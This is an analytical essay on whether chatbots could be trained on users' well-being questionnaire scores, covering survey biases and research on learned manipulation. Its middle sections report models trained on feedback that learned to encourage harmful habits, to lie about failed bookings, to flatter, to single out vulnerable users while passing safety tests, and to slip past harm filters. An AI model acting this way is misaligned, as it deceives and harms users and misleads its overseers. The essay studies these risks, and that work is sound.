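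### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. de Quidt and colleagues measured how far people's answers moved when they heard opposite hints, while Mummolo and Peterson measured whether the gap between two groups changed when both heard the same hypothesis. If people in both groups hear that a chatbot should help and each adds half a point to their satisfaction score, the average rises but the gap stays the same. To widen the gap deliberately, respondents would have to know which group they were in and which way that group should answer, but most saw only one version of the material.

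Demand effects may also depend on attention. When Mummolo and Peterson asked respondents to pick the hypothesis from a list, 33% of those who hadn't been told it chose correctly. Telling respondents the hypothesis raised this share by only 10 to 22 percentage points in most of their early tests, so many people had missed or forgotten a sentence they had read minutes before. *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) reports researcher Gaurav Sood's objection that demand effects may be absent because participants aren't paying attention. If so, the null results would be accurate for inattentive survey-takers but a poor guide to how someone who has confided in a chatbot every evening for a month would answer.

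Mummolo and Peterson note that demand effects in laboratory studies are thought to come mainly from subtle cues the researcher gives in direct conversation, and that an online form doesn't provide these cues. A chatbot is automated but conversational, so it could give such cues too.

*How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) concludes from existing evidence that these effects are probably limited and that good design normally deals with them. That seems right for the experiments they consider, in which the researcher is a stranger and both groups get similar instructions. There is less evidence from everyday settings, where a systematic review, *The effects of demand characteristics on research participant behaviours in non-laboratory settings* (2012), found few studies, most of them of poor quality.

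Random assignment removes demand from the company, the consent form or the questionnaire, since both groups see the same ones, but it doesn't remove demand from the chatbot. For example, the new version might often tell users it hopes they are feeling better, while the old one never does. The strong hints produced a gap of 0.6 standard deviations between people asked for more and people asked for less, so asking in one direction might shift answers by about 0.3. On the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which has a standard deviation of 6.5, that would be about 2 points. People may well be less willing to change an answer about their whole life than a choice about a small sum of money. But even a tenth of that effect would be a problem for a company trying to detect differences of 0.05 standard deviations.

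### The same life, a different score

With response shift, nobody is trying to please anyone: the person answers honestly, but with a changed understanding of the scale.

Suppose a user sees friends once a week and eats alone most evenings. In January, she answers "often" to a question on a form about how often she feels that she lacks companionship. She then spends two months discussing this feeling with a chatbot. In March she answers "sometimes", although she sees friends and eats alone as often as before.

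This could have happened in several ways. She may have decided that "often" should be kept for people who see nobody at all, in which case only her use of the word has changed. She may have begun to count the chatbot as a companion, so that she is now answering a different question. Or she may have stopped expecting friends to call every day and stopped minding the quiet evenings. Psychologists usually define loneliness as the distress of having less company, or less close company, than one wants. By that definition, she really is less lonely in the last case, even though her social life hasn't changed.

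Response shift can also hide an improvement. Levari et al. (2018) showed people a long series of coloured dots and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier said were not. If people judge their own evenings in the same way, a user might have six very lonely evenings and six mildly lonely ones in January, and report only the very lonely ones. In March she has two very lonely evenings and six mildly lonely ones, and reports all eight. Her lonely evenings have fallen from 12 to 8, but the number she reports has risen from 6 to 8. The experiment didn't test questionnaires, so this is only an analogy, but it shows why a flat score doesn't prove that nothing improved.

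A change of standards can be good or bad for a person, depending on what she now believes and what follows from it. Suppose a user took every slow reply from a friend as rejection, and the chatbot helped her see that people are busy. Her new view is more accurate, and a good therapist would have aimed for the same change. If the chatbot instead convinced her that friends aren't worth the trouble, she may give the same answer on the questionnaire but have fewer friends a few months later. It also seems to matter whether she would still endorse the change if she saw how the conversations had caused it. The questionnaire can't distinguish these cases, so a reward based on it would strengthen both kinds of conversation equally.

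Comparing two randomly assigned groups removes response shift caused by growing older, the news or filling in the form, but not shift that only one of the chatbots causes. Researchers can check for this by asking both groups to rate the same fictional person. If users of the new version rate a woman who eats alone most evenings 0.3 points less lonely than users of the old version do, the two groups' standards probably differ by about that much. If they also rate themselves 0.5 points less lonely, about 0.2 points of that difference remain after subtracting the difference in standards. This assumes that people judge themselves and others by the same standard, which they may not.

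Another method is to ask users in March how lonely they were in January, by their present standards, and compare that with their answer about March. This puts both ratings on the same scale, but it relies on memory. Someone who believes the chatbot has helped may remember January as worse than it was.

### Expecting the chatbot to help

People who expect a treatment to work often feel better after receiving it, whatever it contains. Such expectation effects overlap with demand effects, but with an expectation effect the person may really feel better, at least for a while, instead of only saying so. In the notation X = T + B + E, an expectation effect can raise T, while a demand effect raises B.

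Chatbot users nearly always know they are talking to a chatbot, and their beliefs about it affect how they judge it. In a 2023 experiment, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues told one group that a mental health chatbot had caring motives, another that it was manipulative, and a third that it had no motives. Those told it was caring rated it as more trustworthy and empathetic, although the chatbots did not differ between the groups. These ratings of the chatbot don't show that anyone's life satisfaction would have risen.

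Trials without an active comparison are the most vulnerable to expectation effects, because only one group receives anything it could expect to help. Some of what looks like an expectation effect may also come from the high first answers described earlier. Shrout and colleagues point out that when everyone fills in a form at the start, the control group's scores can later fall in a way that looks like a placebo effect.

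A comparison of two chatbots does better, because both groups are using AI and can expect similar things from it. It works fully only if users don't know which version they have. A company that announces a new model with better emotional support, and shows its name at the top of the screen, has given one group a reason to expect more. Hiding the name helps, but users may still work it out from how the chatbot writes. Let p₁ be the share of the new version's users who believe they have the new version, p₀ the share of the old version's users who believe the same, and e the gain that comes from believing it. The bias in the comparison is

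(p₁ − p₀) × e

With p₁ = 0.7, p₀ = 0.4 and e = 0.2 standard deviations, the resulting difference is 0.06 standard deviations, about as large as those found in recent chatbot trials. Researchers can estimate p₁ and p₀ by asking users to guess which version they have. They should ask early, because users who already feel better may take that as a sign that they have the new version.

### Changing who asks, and when

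The simplest remedy is to have someone other than the chatbot ask the questions. In 1999, Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney reported that people rated a computer more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different computer or a paper form did. If they were being polite, people could easily be more polite to a chatbot that remembers personal details about them. A plain form from an outside organization avoids this problem, but it can't undo the effect of anything the chatbot has said beforehand, and users still know what the form is about.

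The researcher's name on the consent form probably matters little. Mummolo and Peterson describe an experiment in which changing the researcher's apparent race and gender on an online consent form had no discernible effect on the results. Whether people feel watched seems to matter more. de Quidt and colleagues compared the effects of their hints with those found in five earlier studies of people dividing money with a stranger, four of which had varied anonymity and one the presence of a foreigner in the room. Giving changed by about 21% on average in those studies, slightly more than the 17% that weak hints produced. It isn't clear how much of this change came from people guessing what the researcher wanted, because elaborately assuring people that nobody can identify them may itself suggest that the researcher expects them to be selfish.

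Anonymity is also hard to combine with training, which requires linking each score to the conversations that preceded it. The company could replace names with codes and let an outside body hold the key, but this would reduce users' wish to please only if they believed the company couldn't identify them. Anonymity is easier to preserve in evaluation, because researchers only need to know which version of the model each respondent used.

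Giving the questionnaire later reduces the effect of short-lived influences. A good mood after a pleasant chat fades, and so probably does the feeling of owing the chatbot a kind answer. A change in the standard people use when answering can last much longer, and users who are attached to a chatbot may feel just as loyal to it two weeks later. Waiting also gives other events in users' lives more time to affect the score.

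Researchers can also equalize the pressure instead of removing it. De Quidt and colleagues paid people different rates for a task but gave them all the same hint about what the researchers wanted. The estimated effect of pay stayed within 10% of the estimate without the hint. A company could likewise put the same sentence above the questionnaire for users of both versions, for example that it expects most people to report feeling better. This should help if the sentence overrides what users had already guessed, but that seems unlikely after a month of conversations with an eager-sounding chatbot.

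Finally, researchers can give the questionnaire to only half of each version's users before the month, and to everyone after it. If the difference between versions is the same in both halves, the first questionnaire has not distorted it. The test needs many people because it compares two differences, each with its own error. Detecting a discrepancy of 0.1 standard deviations between them takes about 3,100 people in each of the four groups, or roughly 12,500 in all, compared with 3,200 for a simple comparison of two versions.

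The early questionnaire is still worth including in most evaluations. It lowers later reports of distress, but by about the same amount in both groups, and it can greatly reduce the number of people needed. Measuring some groups only once is most justified when one of the chatbots asks its users the same things as the questionnaire.

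## Can a model learn to influence the answers?

Mood, flattery and expectation can distort people's answers to a questionnaire even when nobody is trying to exploit these effects. Training a model on the scores rewards replies that exploit them, so the model can learn to influence people's answers without anyone having designed it to.

### Six routes to a higher score

A model could raise questionnaire scores in at least six ways without helping anyone. In experiments, models trained on feedback have learned two of them, flattering users and hiding bad news. A third is encouraging attachment. Users do become attached to chatbots and may answer more favorably out of loyalty, but no experiment seems to have shown a model learning to encourage attachment because it raised a questionnaire score. Lowering people's standards, giving the questionnaire at a good moment and driving away unhappy users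 are so far only possibilities.

A model that lowered a user's standards would cause a response shift. For example, a chatbot might keep comparing a user's marriage with her sister's divorce instead of with the marriage she once hoped for.

A model could raise scores through timing if it can affect when the questions appear, for example because the app shows the form at a natural break in the conversation. Suppose passing moods move a user's life satisfaction total up and down with a standard deviation of 2 points. Her score at the best of five random moments would then typically be about 2.3 points above her average. Sending the form on a fixed date mostly prevents this, though a model with access to the date could still be especially pleasant to her the day before.

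An average score can rise just because unhappy users leave. Suppose 100 users have an average score of 22, and the ten unhappiest average 12. If those ten quit without returning the form, the average of the rest is 23.1, though nobody's answer has changed. That rise of about 0.17 standard deviations is larger than most chatbot trials have found for well-being. Training could also reward the model for losing these users. The algorithm usually compares each score with the average, so a low score counts against the reply that led to it. If the company drops missing scores, a reply that makes an unhappy user leave avoids that penalty. The remedy is to follow up with everyone who started, including those who left.

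### Training on simulated thumbs-ups

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the central experiment on learned influence, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to earn thumbs-ups from simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, wrote about 128,000 opening situations in four settings. In each round, Llama replied to a sample of the simulated users, and another language model scored how much each user would have liked the replies. They marked the highest-scoring conversations as good and the lowest-scoring as bad, then trained Llama with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which makes replies marked good more likely and those marked bad less likely. They repeated this process until the scores stopped rising.

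Llama already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all of these situations. But within a few rounds, harmful behaviour had appeared or increased in every setting.

In the therapy setting, users described a temptation such as gambling, drinking or violence and gave good feedback when the model supported it. The model learned to encourage these users, stopped mentioning the consequences and sometimes offered practical advice. In the political setting, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user's question implied, however extreme.

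In the booking setting, the user wanted a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to get bad feedback, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to suggest that the trip was a bad idea, or to ask for more details without mentioning the error. Each of these responses delayed the user's disappointment until after they had given feedback.

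The fourth setting involved users who were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The simulation assumed that those who went ahead would enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. The model raised its score by changing what users did, and no rewording of the rating question would prevent that.

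The same training also increased harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, over three times the size of the Llama model.

### Why a vulnerable 2% is enough

Users of a therapy chatbot are unlikely to all reward encouragement to drink, so the researchers divided the simulated users into two groups. Vulnerable users, who were gullible or dependent, gave good feedback for harmful encouragement, and independent users did not. Even when vulnerable users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and kept giving everyone else sensible advice. It could distinguish the groups using the background information it received about each user. The results held even when this information did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

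A little algebra shows why such a small group has so much influence. The average reward is

0.02 × R(replies to vulnerable users) + 0.98 × R(replies to other users)

If the model can tell the groups apart, it can change its replies to one without changing its replies to the other. The highest-reward behaviour towards the vulnerable group then depends only on that group's rewards, not on those from the other 98%. When vulnerable users are a small share of the total, the model learns this behaviour more slowly because it trains on fewer conversations with them, but it eventually learns the same behaviour.

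A questionnaire reward would create the same opportunity, because a chatbot that talks with someone for a month learns a lot about them. It could challenge users who respond well to challenge and flatter those who answer more favorably when flattered.

Models trained this way often scored no worse than the original model on published tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores were the same as before training. The test questions didn't contain the cues that set off the harmful behaviour, so finding it required looking at conversations like those in training.

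### Filters that helped and filters that backfired

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, one of which was to mix ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. In the therapy setting, this did little to reduce the harmful encouragement but improved the model's scores on the published tests, which made the model look safer than it was.

They also had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and veto harmful ones before training. They compared a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, a five-point harm rating with a low cut-off, and a version that used vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Vetoes often reduced the harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about bookings under the filter but learned to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by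 raising doubts about the weather in New York. This is harder to catch because it is not obviously dishonest.

Filtering can fail even when the judge detects harm. In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, yet the trained model still produced replies that the same judge classified as harmful. Some borderline conversations had passed the filter, and they encouraged the same behavior as the removed ones. A company that filtered questionnaire-based training for flattery might have the same problem with replies that were slightly too admiring.

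The researchers also let one trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Such written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at a reply. But the result suggests that a company couldn't check a model trained on well-being scores just by reading its reasoning, because "this will make the user happier" would fit any reply that raises the score, even a harmful one.

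### How realistic is the feedback?

The researchers concede that their simulated feedback does not represent real users in every setting, and they describe the fourth setting as unrealistic. But they argue that some real people surely do reward harmful replies, because people like agreement, judge replies before seeing the consequences, and can't see everything a chatbot does. The result for 2% of users suggests that a few such people would be enough.

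This is a good defence of a limited conclusion. The experiment can't show how many real people would reward harmful replies, or how strongly, because the researchers instructed the simulators to reward them. It does show that ordinary training quickly finds such a weakness when there is one. Williams and colleagues didn't use real users because of the cost and the ethical problems, but they point to a study from the same year by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and programming questions.

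More recent research provides some of the missing evidence about people, although it doesn't repeat the training. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that 37.5% of the chatbot messages it studied told users that they or their ideas had great significance. The logs come from conversations that had gone badly wrong, so the figure doesn't show how common this is in ordinary use. But it does show that real chatbots flatter some people about as heavily as the simulated therapist did.

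### What flattery does to people's judgements

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how people respond to flattery. The researchers first asked 11 language models for advice. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, and when an online community had agreed that someone was in the wrong, the models sided with the person in 51% of cases.

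They then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. On seven-point scales, people who talked with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points higher on being in the right and 0.49 points lower on willingness to repair the relationship. But they also rated its replies about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it for similar questions, so a company that relied on these ratings would choose the chatbot that made people less willing to repair their relationships.

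The participants also filled in the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, a validated scale with several items that cover competence and integrity. The endorsing chatbot scored 6% to 9% higher in two of the experiments. So a chatbot can raise its score on such a scale by endorsing whatever people did. However, people filled in the scale just after the conversation, and their answers were about the chatbot, not about their own lives.

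The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement. Part of the difference may therefore come from people's dislike of criticism. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using a second language model to remove approving phrases from the neutral chatbot's replies. Among 391 people who discussed a personal situation, those who used the sycophantic chatbot still rated its emotional support 0.54 standard deviations higher than those who used the neutral one, and its support for their self-esteem 0.73 higher. The two groups rated the information they received about the same.

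A model that learned whom to flatter would gain more than one that flattered everybody, because users respond to flattery differently. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), many users described it as an irritating delay before the answer. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), most novices working on problems couldn't tell a very sycophantic chatbot from a less sycophantic one and gave both similarly high ratings, even though the sycophancy misled them. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabeled chatbots, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one and the rest chose a neutral or challenging one.

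### Changing a self-rating without changing the facts

A life satisfaction questionnaire asks people about themselves, so the most relevant experiments are those in which a chatbot changed how people described themselves. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Steve Rathje and colleagues, comes closest, with three experiments on 3,285 people. Participants had a short conversation about a political issue such as gun control. The first experiment randomly assigned them to GPT-4o with no special instructions, a version told to affirm their views, a version told to question them, or a control chatbot that talked about cats and dogs (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*).

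The affirming chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain. They also led people to rate themselves further above average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. A brief conversation about gun control can't plausibly make anyone more intelligent, so the higher self-ratings reflect an increase in B, in the notation X = T + B + E, with no change in the trait itself.

The same result would mean something different on a self-esteem scale, which is meant to measure how favourably people view themselves. On a life satisfaction scale, its meaning depends on what the flattery changed. Someone who overrates her intelligence may be more satisfied with her life as a result, though this may not last once she acts on the mistaken belief.

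In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated the effects of validation and one-sided facts. People enjoyed the conversations mainly because of the validation, but their views became more extreme and certain mainly because of the one-sided facts. This matters for a questionnaire given weeks later, because enjoyment probably fades faster than a changed belief.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how selected facts can mislead even a careful reasoner. Suppose a user is 50% sure that her colleagues respect her, and a chatbot reminds her of three incidents, each twice as likely to happen if they do as if they don't. If the three were a fair sample, she should be 89% sure, because the odds have doubled three times, from 1:1 to 8:1. But if the chatbot chose them because they fitted what she hoped, they are much weaker evidence than they seem. If she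 treated them as a fair sample anyway, she would sincerely report more satisfaction with her work.

### What real users reward

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues, two of them at Anthropic, used language models to sort 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. They looked for what they called disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, in which Claude, for example, confirmed delusions, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Milder cases were more common in personal matters, and roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential.

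The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations in which users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. This doesn't prove that users liked the harmful part, because the users who click are not typical, a rating covers the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a better reply.

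Ratings were above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. People marked a chatbot down for harm they recognized, and someone with a false belief usually doesn't realize it is false. A later questionnaire gives people more time to discover mistakes, but only those with visible consequences.

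Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model, the kind of reward model that companies use in training, favoured disempowering replies. Anthropic had trained this one to value helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each, and looked at which ones the preference model scored highest. Selecting more strictly by its scores barely changed how common disempowering replies were. The preference model was therefore less of a problem than raw thumbs-ups might have been, but it offered no real protection.

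The same study found many users who treated Claude as a therapist or a romantic partner. Signs of disempowerment were more common among more attached users, but the study can't show whether attachment caused them. Problematic conversations also became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025. One possible reason is that the kind of people who give feedback had changed, which would make average ratings hard to compare over time.

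### The update OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, according to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*.

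In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the blogger lennxa reposted OpenAI's description of a model that not only complimented users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had tested the model before releasing it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some expert testers thought it seemed slightly off, but the company's standard tests didn't detect the problem and a trial with a small number of users went well. That trial relied on thumbs-ups, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model, so OpenAI was judging the model partly by the signal it had just trained on. A company that trained a chatbot on a loneliness scale and then tested it with the same scale would miss problems for the same reason.

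The episode is the best example of this problem in a deployed model, but it was not a controlled experiment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI thinks several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. That diagnosis seems to be a reason to ask people later how they are doing.

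### From a thumbs-up to a scale answered weeks later

Waiting probably does help against ordinary flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. After the sessions, users of the sycophantic version reported feeling better and more understood than users of the neutral one. If these answers had been the reward, the sycophantic version would have received a higher reward than the neutral one.

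On the slower measures, however, general emotional well-being did not differ between the versions. Satisfaction with real-world social contact was lower in the sycophantic group (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group), although both groups spent about as much time with other people. A reward based on social satisfaction would therefore have penalized flattery. The researchers suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot makes people expect more of their friends. The findings fit the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which warm chatbots didn't improve scores on well-being scales.

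Three weeks of flattery also did not clearly raise people's opinion of themselves. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group rated themselves 0.06 standard deviations further above the average person. The confidence interval, estimated from the p-value, is roughly −0.05 to 0.17, so a small effect is still possible. The larger change Rathje and colleagues found may have been short-lived, or may depend on talking about politics, where people often feel cleverer than their opponents.

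But the researchers only instructed the sycophantic chatbot in this trial to agree with people, and didn't train it to raise a later score. If flattery doesn't raise life satisfaction three weeks later, training on life satisfaction won't reinforce flattery for long, and the model will try other kinds of reply. These might be helpful, or they might present selected facts, lower people's standards or do something nobody has thought of. The trial therefore shows that one crude method fails, which is weaker evidence than if a model had been trained to raise the score by any method and had failed.

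Having several items protects against a model's influence only when that influence affects some items more than others. If flattery makes a person agree 0.2 points more with each of the five statements on the Satisfaction with Life Scale, the total rises by one point. This bias is five times as large as the bias in a single item, but the standard deviation of the random errors grows only by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, because the errors partly cancel. A longer scale therefore makes shared bias easier to distinguish from random error during training, just as it does with real improvement.

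Psychiatry offers another reason to expect the problem to carry over. Tahseen's *When AI Colludes* (2026) compares training on users' judgements with a clinical error called collusion, in which a clinician accepts a patient's account without checking it. Patients may play down their symptoms to avoid detention, for example, or exaggerate them to get a certain drug. By Tahseen's definition, a system is open to collusion when nobody has assessed how reliable its source is, training rewards agreement with that source, and nothing checks the source's account against other evidence. Training on the PHQ-9 alone would come close to meeting all three conditions, because the scale's validation does not cover people who have used a model trained on it.

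The best counterargument is that one score for a month of replies may be too weak a signal to teach a model something as subtle as influencing the answers. Williams and colleagues met a mild version of this problem. When they trained on conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much beyond what they had seen with one or two steps. Their method dates from 2024, and they expect better ones to make long-term influence easier to learn. A signal that weak would also keep a model from learning to help, so a company couldn't rely on the weakness to prevent influence and still expect the reward to work.

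Delaying the questionnaire also gives people time to discover some deceptions. The traveller whose chatbot invented a booking will find out at the airport, well before she fills in a questionnaire a month later, and a score that reflects her anger would discourage the lie. Delay doesn't help with harm that people don't discover, such as a friendship that quietly lapses because the chatbot always took the user's side.

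If the company trains only on predicted scores instead of waiting for the real ones, the chatbot again gets a quick reward for each reply and can learn whatever raises the predicted score. The experiments on thumbs-ups then apply almost directly, except that the model also exploits the predictor's mistakes, not just people's.

A direct test would train a model on scores that real users gave weeks after using it, then compare its users with those of a model without this training, on both the scale used in training and measures that were not. No such experiment appears to have been run. Existing evidence suggests that models readily learn to influence quick ratings, while plain flattery seems to do little to raise ratings given later. Nobody knows what other methods a model might find if it were trained extensively to raise questionnaire scores.

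## What happened when people's self-reports became targets?

Nobody has yet trained a chatbot extensively on questionnaire scores, but people have been under pressure to raise such scores for decades. Employers give personality tests to job applicants, universities judge teachers by their students' ratings, and American hospitals earn a little more when patients report good care. Researchers have studied job applicants most thoroughly, but a chatbot trained on its users' scores is closer to the teachers and hospitals, who gain from other people's answers rather than their own.

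### How far job applicants raise their scores

In 1999, Chockalingam Viswesvaran and Deniz Ones combined the results of many experiments that tested how far people could raise their personality scores when asked to. People told to make a good impression scored 0.48 to 0.65 standard deviations higher on the Big Five traits than other people told to answer honestly. When the same people answered both ways, the gains ranged from 0.47 to 0.93, with the largest in emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism.

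Real job applicants distort their answers less than this. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson and colleagues, 2006) combined 33 studies that compared applicants with non-applicants. Applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on emotional stability, but only 0.13 higher on openness and 0.11 higher on extraversion. The order of the traits by size of difference changed for some jobs, such as sales, which suggests that applicants mostly exaggerate the traits they think the job requires.

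People who apply for jobs may also really differ from people who don't. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* (Hu and Connelly, 2021) avoided this problem by combining 20 studies in which the same people took a test once as applicants and once with nothing at stake. *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (ITB Academic Tests, 2026) reports that the average shifts were moderate, for example 0.44 for extraversion and 0.59 for conscientiousness.

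Averages like these hide large differences between people. *Do applicants fake?* describes a study in which researchers asked job applicants to retake the test later and answer honestly. Between 30% and 50% had raised their scores when applying, depending on how large a difference the researchers required to count it.

### Do inflated scores still predict job performance?

If every applicant added the same amount to their questionnaire score, their ranking would stay the same and the employer would lose nothing. Psychologists have argued for decades about how close real applicants come to this.

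Recent evidence suggests that faking makes personality tests less predictive but doesn't make them useless. In *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion‐Related Validity of Personality Assessments*, Speer, Delacruz and colleagues compared 80 pairs of samples, one honest and one with a motive to fake. Faking reduced the correlation between test scores and outcomes such as job performance to between 64% and 72% of its honest level, depending on the trait. In *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings*, Loy, Christiansen and colleagues found a larger drop in matched studies, from 0.27 to 0.12. In unmatched studies, which covered many more people but compared different tests and jobs, the correlation fell only from 0.17 to 0.13.

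These ratios also indicate how much faking reorders people. Suppose applicants' answers predict performance only because they still partly follow the honest ones, and both sets of answers contain the same proportion of random error. Then

validity under faking / honest validity = correlation between faked and honest scores, with random error removed

A ratio of 64% to 72% therefore implies a correlation of about 0.7, which leaves room for a good deal of reordering.

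The size of the average shift is a poor guide to how well people's ranking is preserved. Weissenbacher, Jud and Krammer (2025), in *Testing personality in student selection*, tested 448 applicants for teacher training in Austria, first in a voluntary survey and then in the admission exam. Average emotional stability rose from 3.48 to 3.97 on a five-point scale, or 0.73 of the survey's standard deviation. Conscientiousness rose much less, from 4.30 to 4.44. The published figures imply that, corrected for measurement error, the correlation between the two occasions was roughly 0.9 for emotional stability and 0.8 for conscientiousness. So applicants kept their ranking on emotional stability at least as well as on conscientiousness, even though average emotional stability rose more.

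Some psychologists think faking can be useful, because a person who can work out which answers score well on a personality test can also work out what a boss or a customer wants. Tett and Simonet (2021), in *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests*, review the evidence and find it inconsistent. One study linked faking to better sales performance, another found no link between sales and impression management on the test, and others linked faking to misconduct at work.

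Tett and Simonet's main objection would hold even if faking improved prediction. Suppose a firm hires wedding planners with a test of conscientiousness, and the high scorers do well because they are good at impressing people. The firm has measured social skill, and it still doesn't know which planners are conscientious. They also point out that people who see themselves as careless can raise their scores the most by faking, so the applicants who gain most may be the ones the firm least wants.

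Faking can also make a questionnaire look more reliable. If applicants shift all their answers in the same direction, the items correlate more strongly and Cronbach's alpha rises. A company that checked only alpha while training a chatbot on a scale could easily mistake a growing bias for better measurement.

Even if faking mostly shifts averages and leaves the ranking alone, as the hopeful view holds, that doesn't make a scale safe to use as a reward. An employer can still use inflated scores because it compares applicants who are all under the same pressure. But a company choosing between versions of a chatbot compares their averages, and one version's average may be more inflated than another's.

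### Teachers whose students rate them

Many universities use students' ratings of their teachers to decide whom to promote, although students can rarely tell how much they have learned. To test the ratings, researchers need students who didn't choose their teachers and a measure of learning that the teachers don't control.

*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) used records on 10,534 students whom the United States Air Force Academy had randomly assigned to professors in compulsory courses. All sections of introductory calculus had the same syllabus and exam, and each professor marked one question across all students' exams. The students then had to take more advanced courses that built on calculus. Carrell and West could therefore estimate each professor's effect on results in calculus and, separately, in the later courses.

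Professors tended to get better ratings if their students did well in calculus (rank correlation 0.36), but worse ratings if their students did well in later courses (−0.31). The professor with the worst record in later courses had the sixth-best ratings. Every professor had a copy of the calculus exam in advance. Less experienced professors' students did better on it but worse in later courses, perhaps because those professors kept closely to what the exam would cover.

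Despite the negative correlation, the harm to any one student would be small. If the academy hired only professors whose ratings were two standard deviations above average, a correlation of −0.31 implies that they would be about 0.6 standard deviations worse than average at preparing students for later courses. A professor one standard deviation better than average at this raised later results by only 0.05 standard deviations, so hiring this way would lower later results by about 0.03 standard deviations.

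Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2011), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, found much the same at Bocconi University, a civilian university in Milan. Bocconi had randomly assigned the students who entered in 1998 to classes for each compulsory course. The researchers judged each class's teaching by how its students did in other compulsory courses, mostly later ones. A teacher one standard deviation more effective by this measure received ratings of overall teaching quality about half a standard deviation lower, enough to move a teacher from the middle of the ranking to the 31st percentile. Teachers whose students did well in the teacher's own exam received better ratings, even though students gave the ratings before taking the exam.

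Braga and colleagues explain this with a model in which students rate how pleasant the course was for them, including how hard they had to work. A student's grade is

μh(e) + (1 − μ)x

where e is the student's effort, μ is the share of real teaching, and 1 − μ is the share of drilling for the exam, which gives everyone the grade x without effort. Effort costs the student e²/2η, where η is ability. In the simplest case, h(e) = e. Under a teacher who only drills, the student makes no effort and ends up with a satisfaction of x. Under a teacher who only does real teaching, the best choice of effort is e = η, which gives a satisfaction of η − η/2 = η/2. So only students with η greater than 2x prefer the better teacher. As the model predicts, ratings from classes with more high-ability students were closer to the teachers' real effectiveness.

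A chatbot that challenges its users could have the same problem. If facing a difficult decision is unpleasant now but helps a year later, a questionnaire given after a month may record most of the unpleasantness and little of the benefit. Waiting longer would help, but the Bocconi results also suggest that the people who most need help might be the ones who give the chatbot low ratings.

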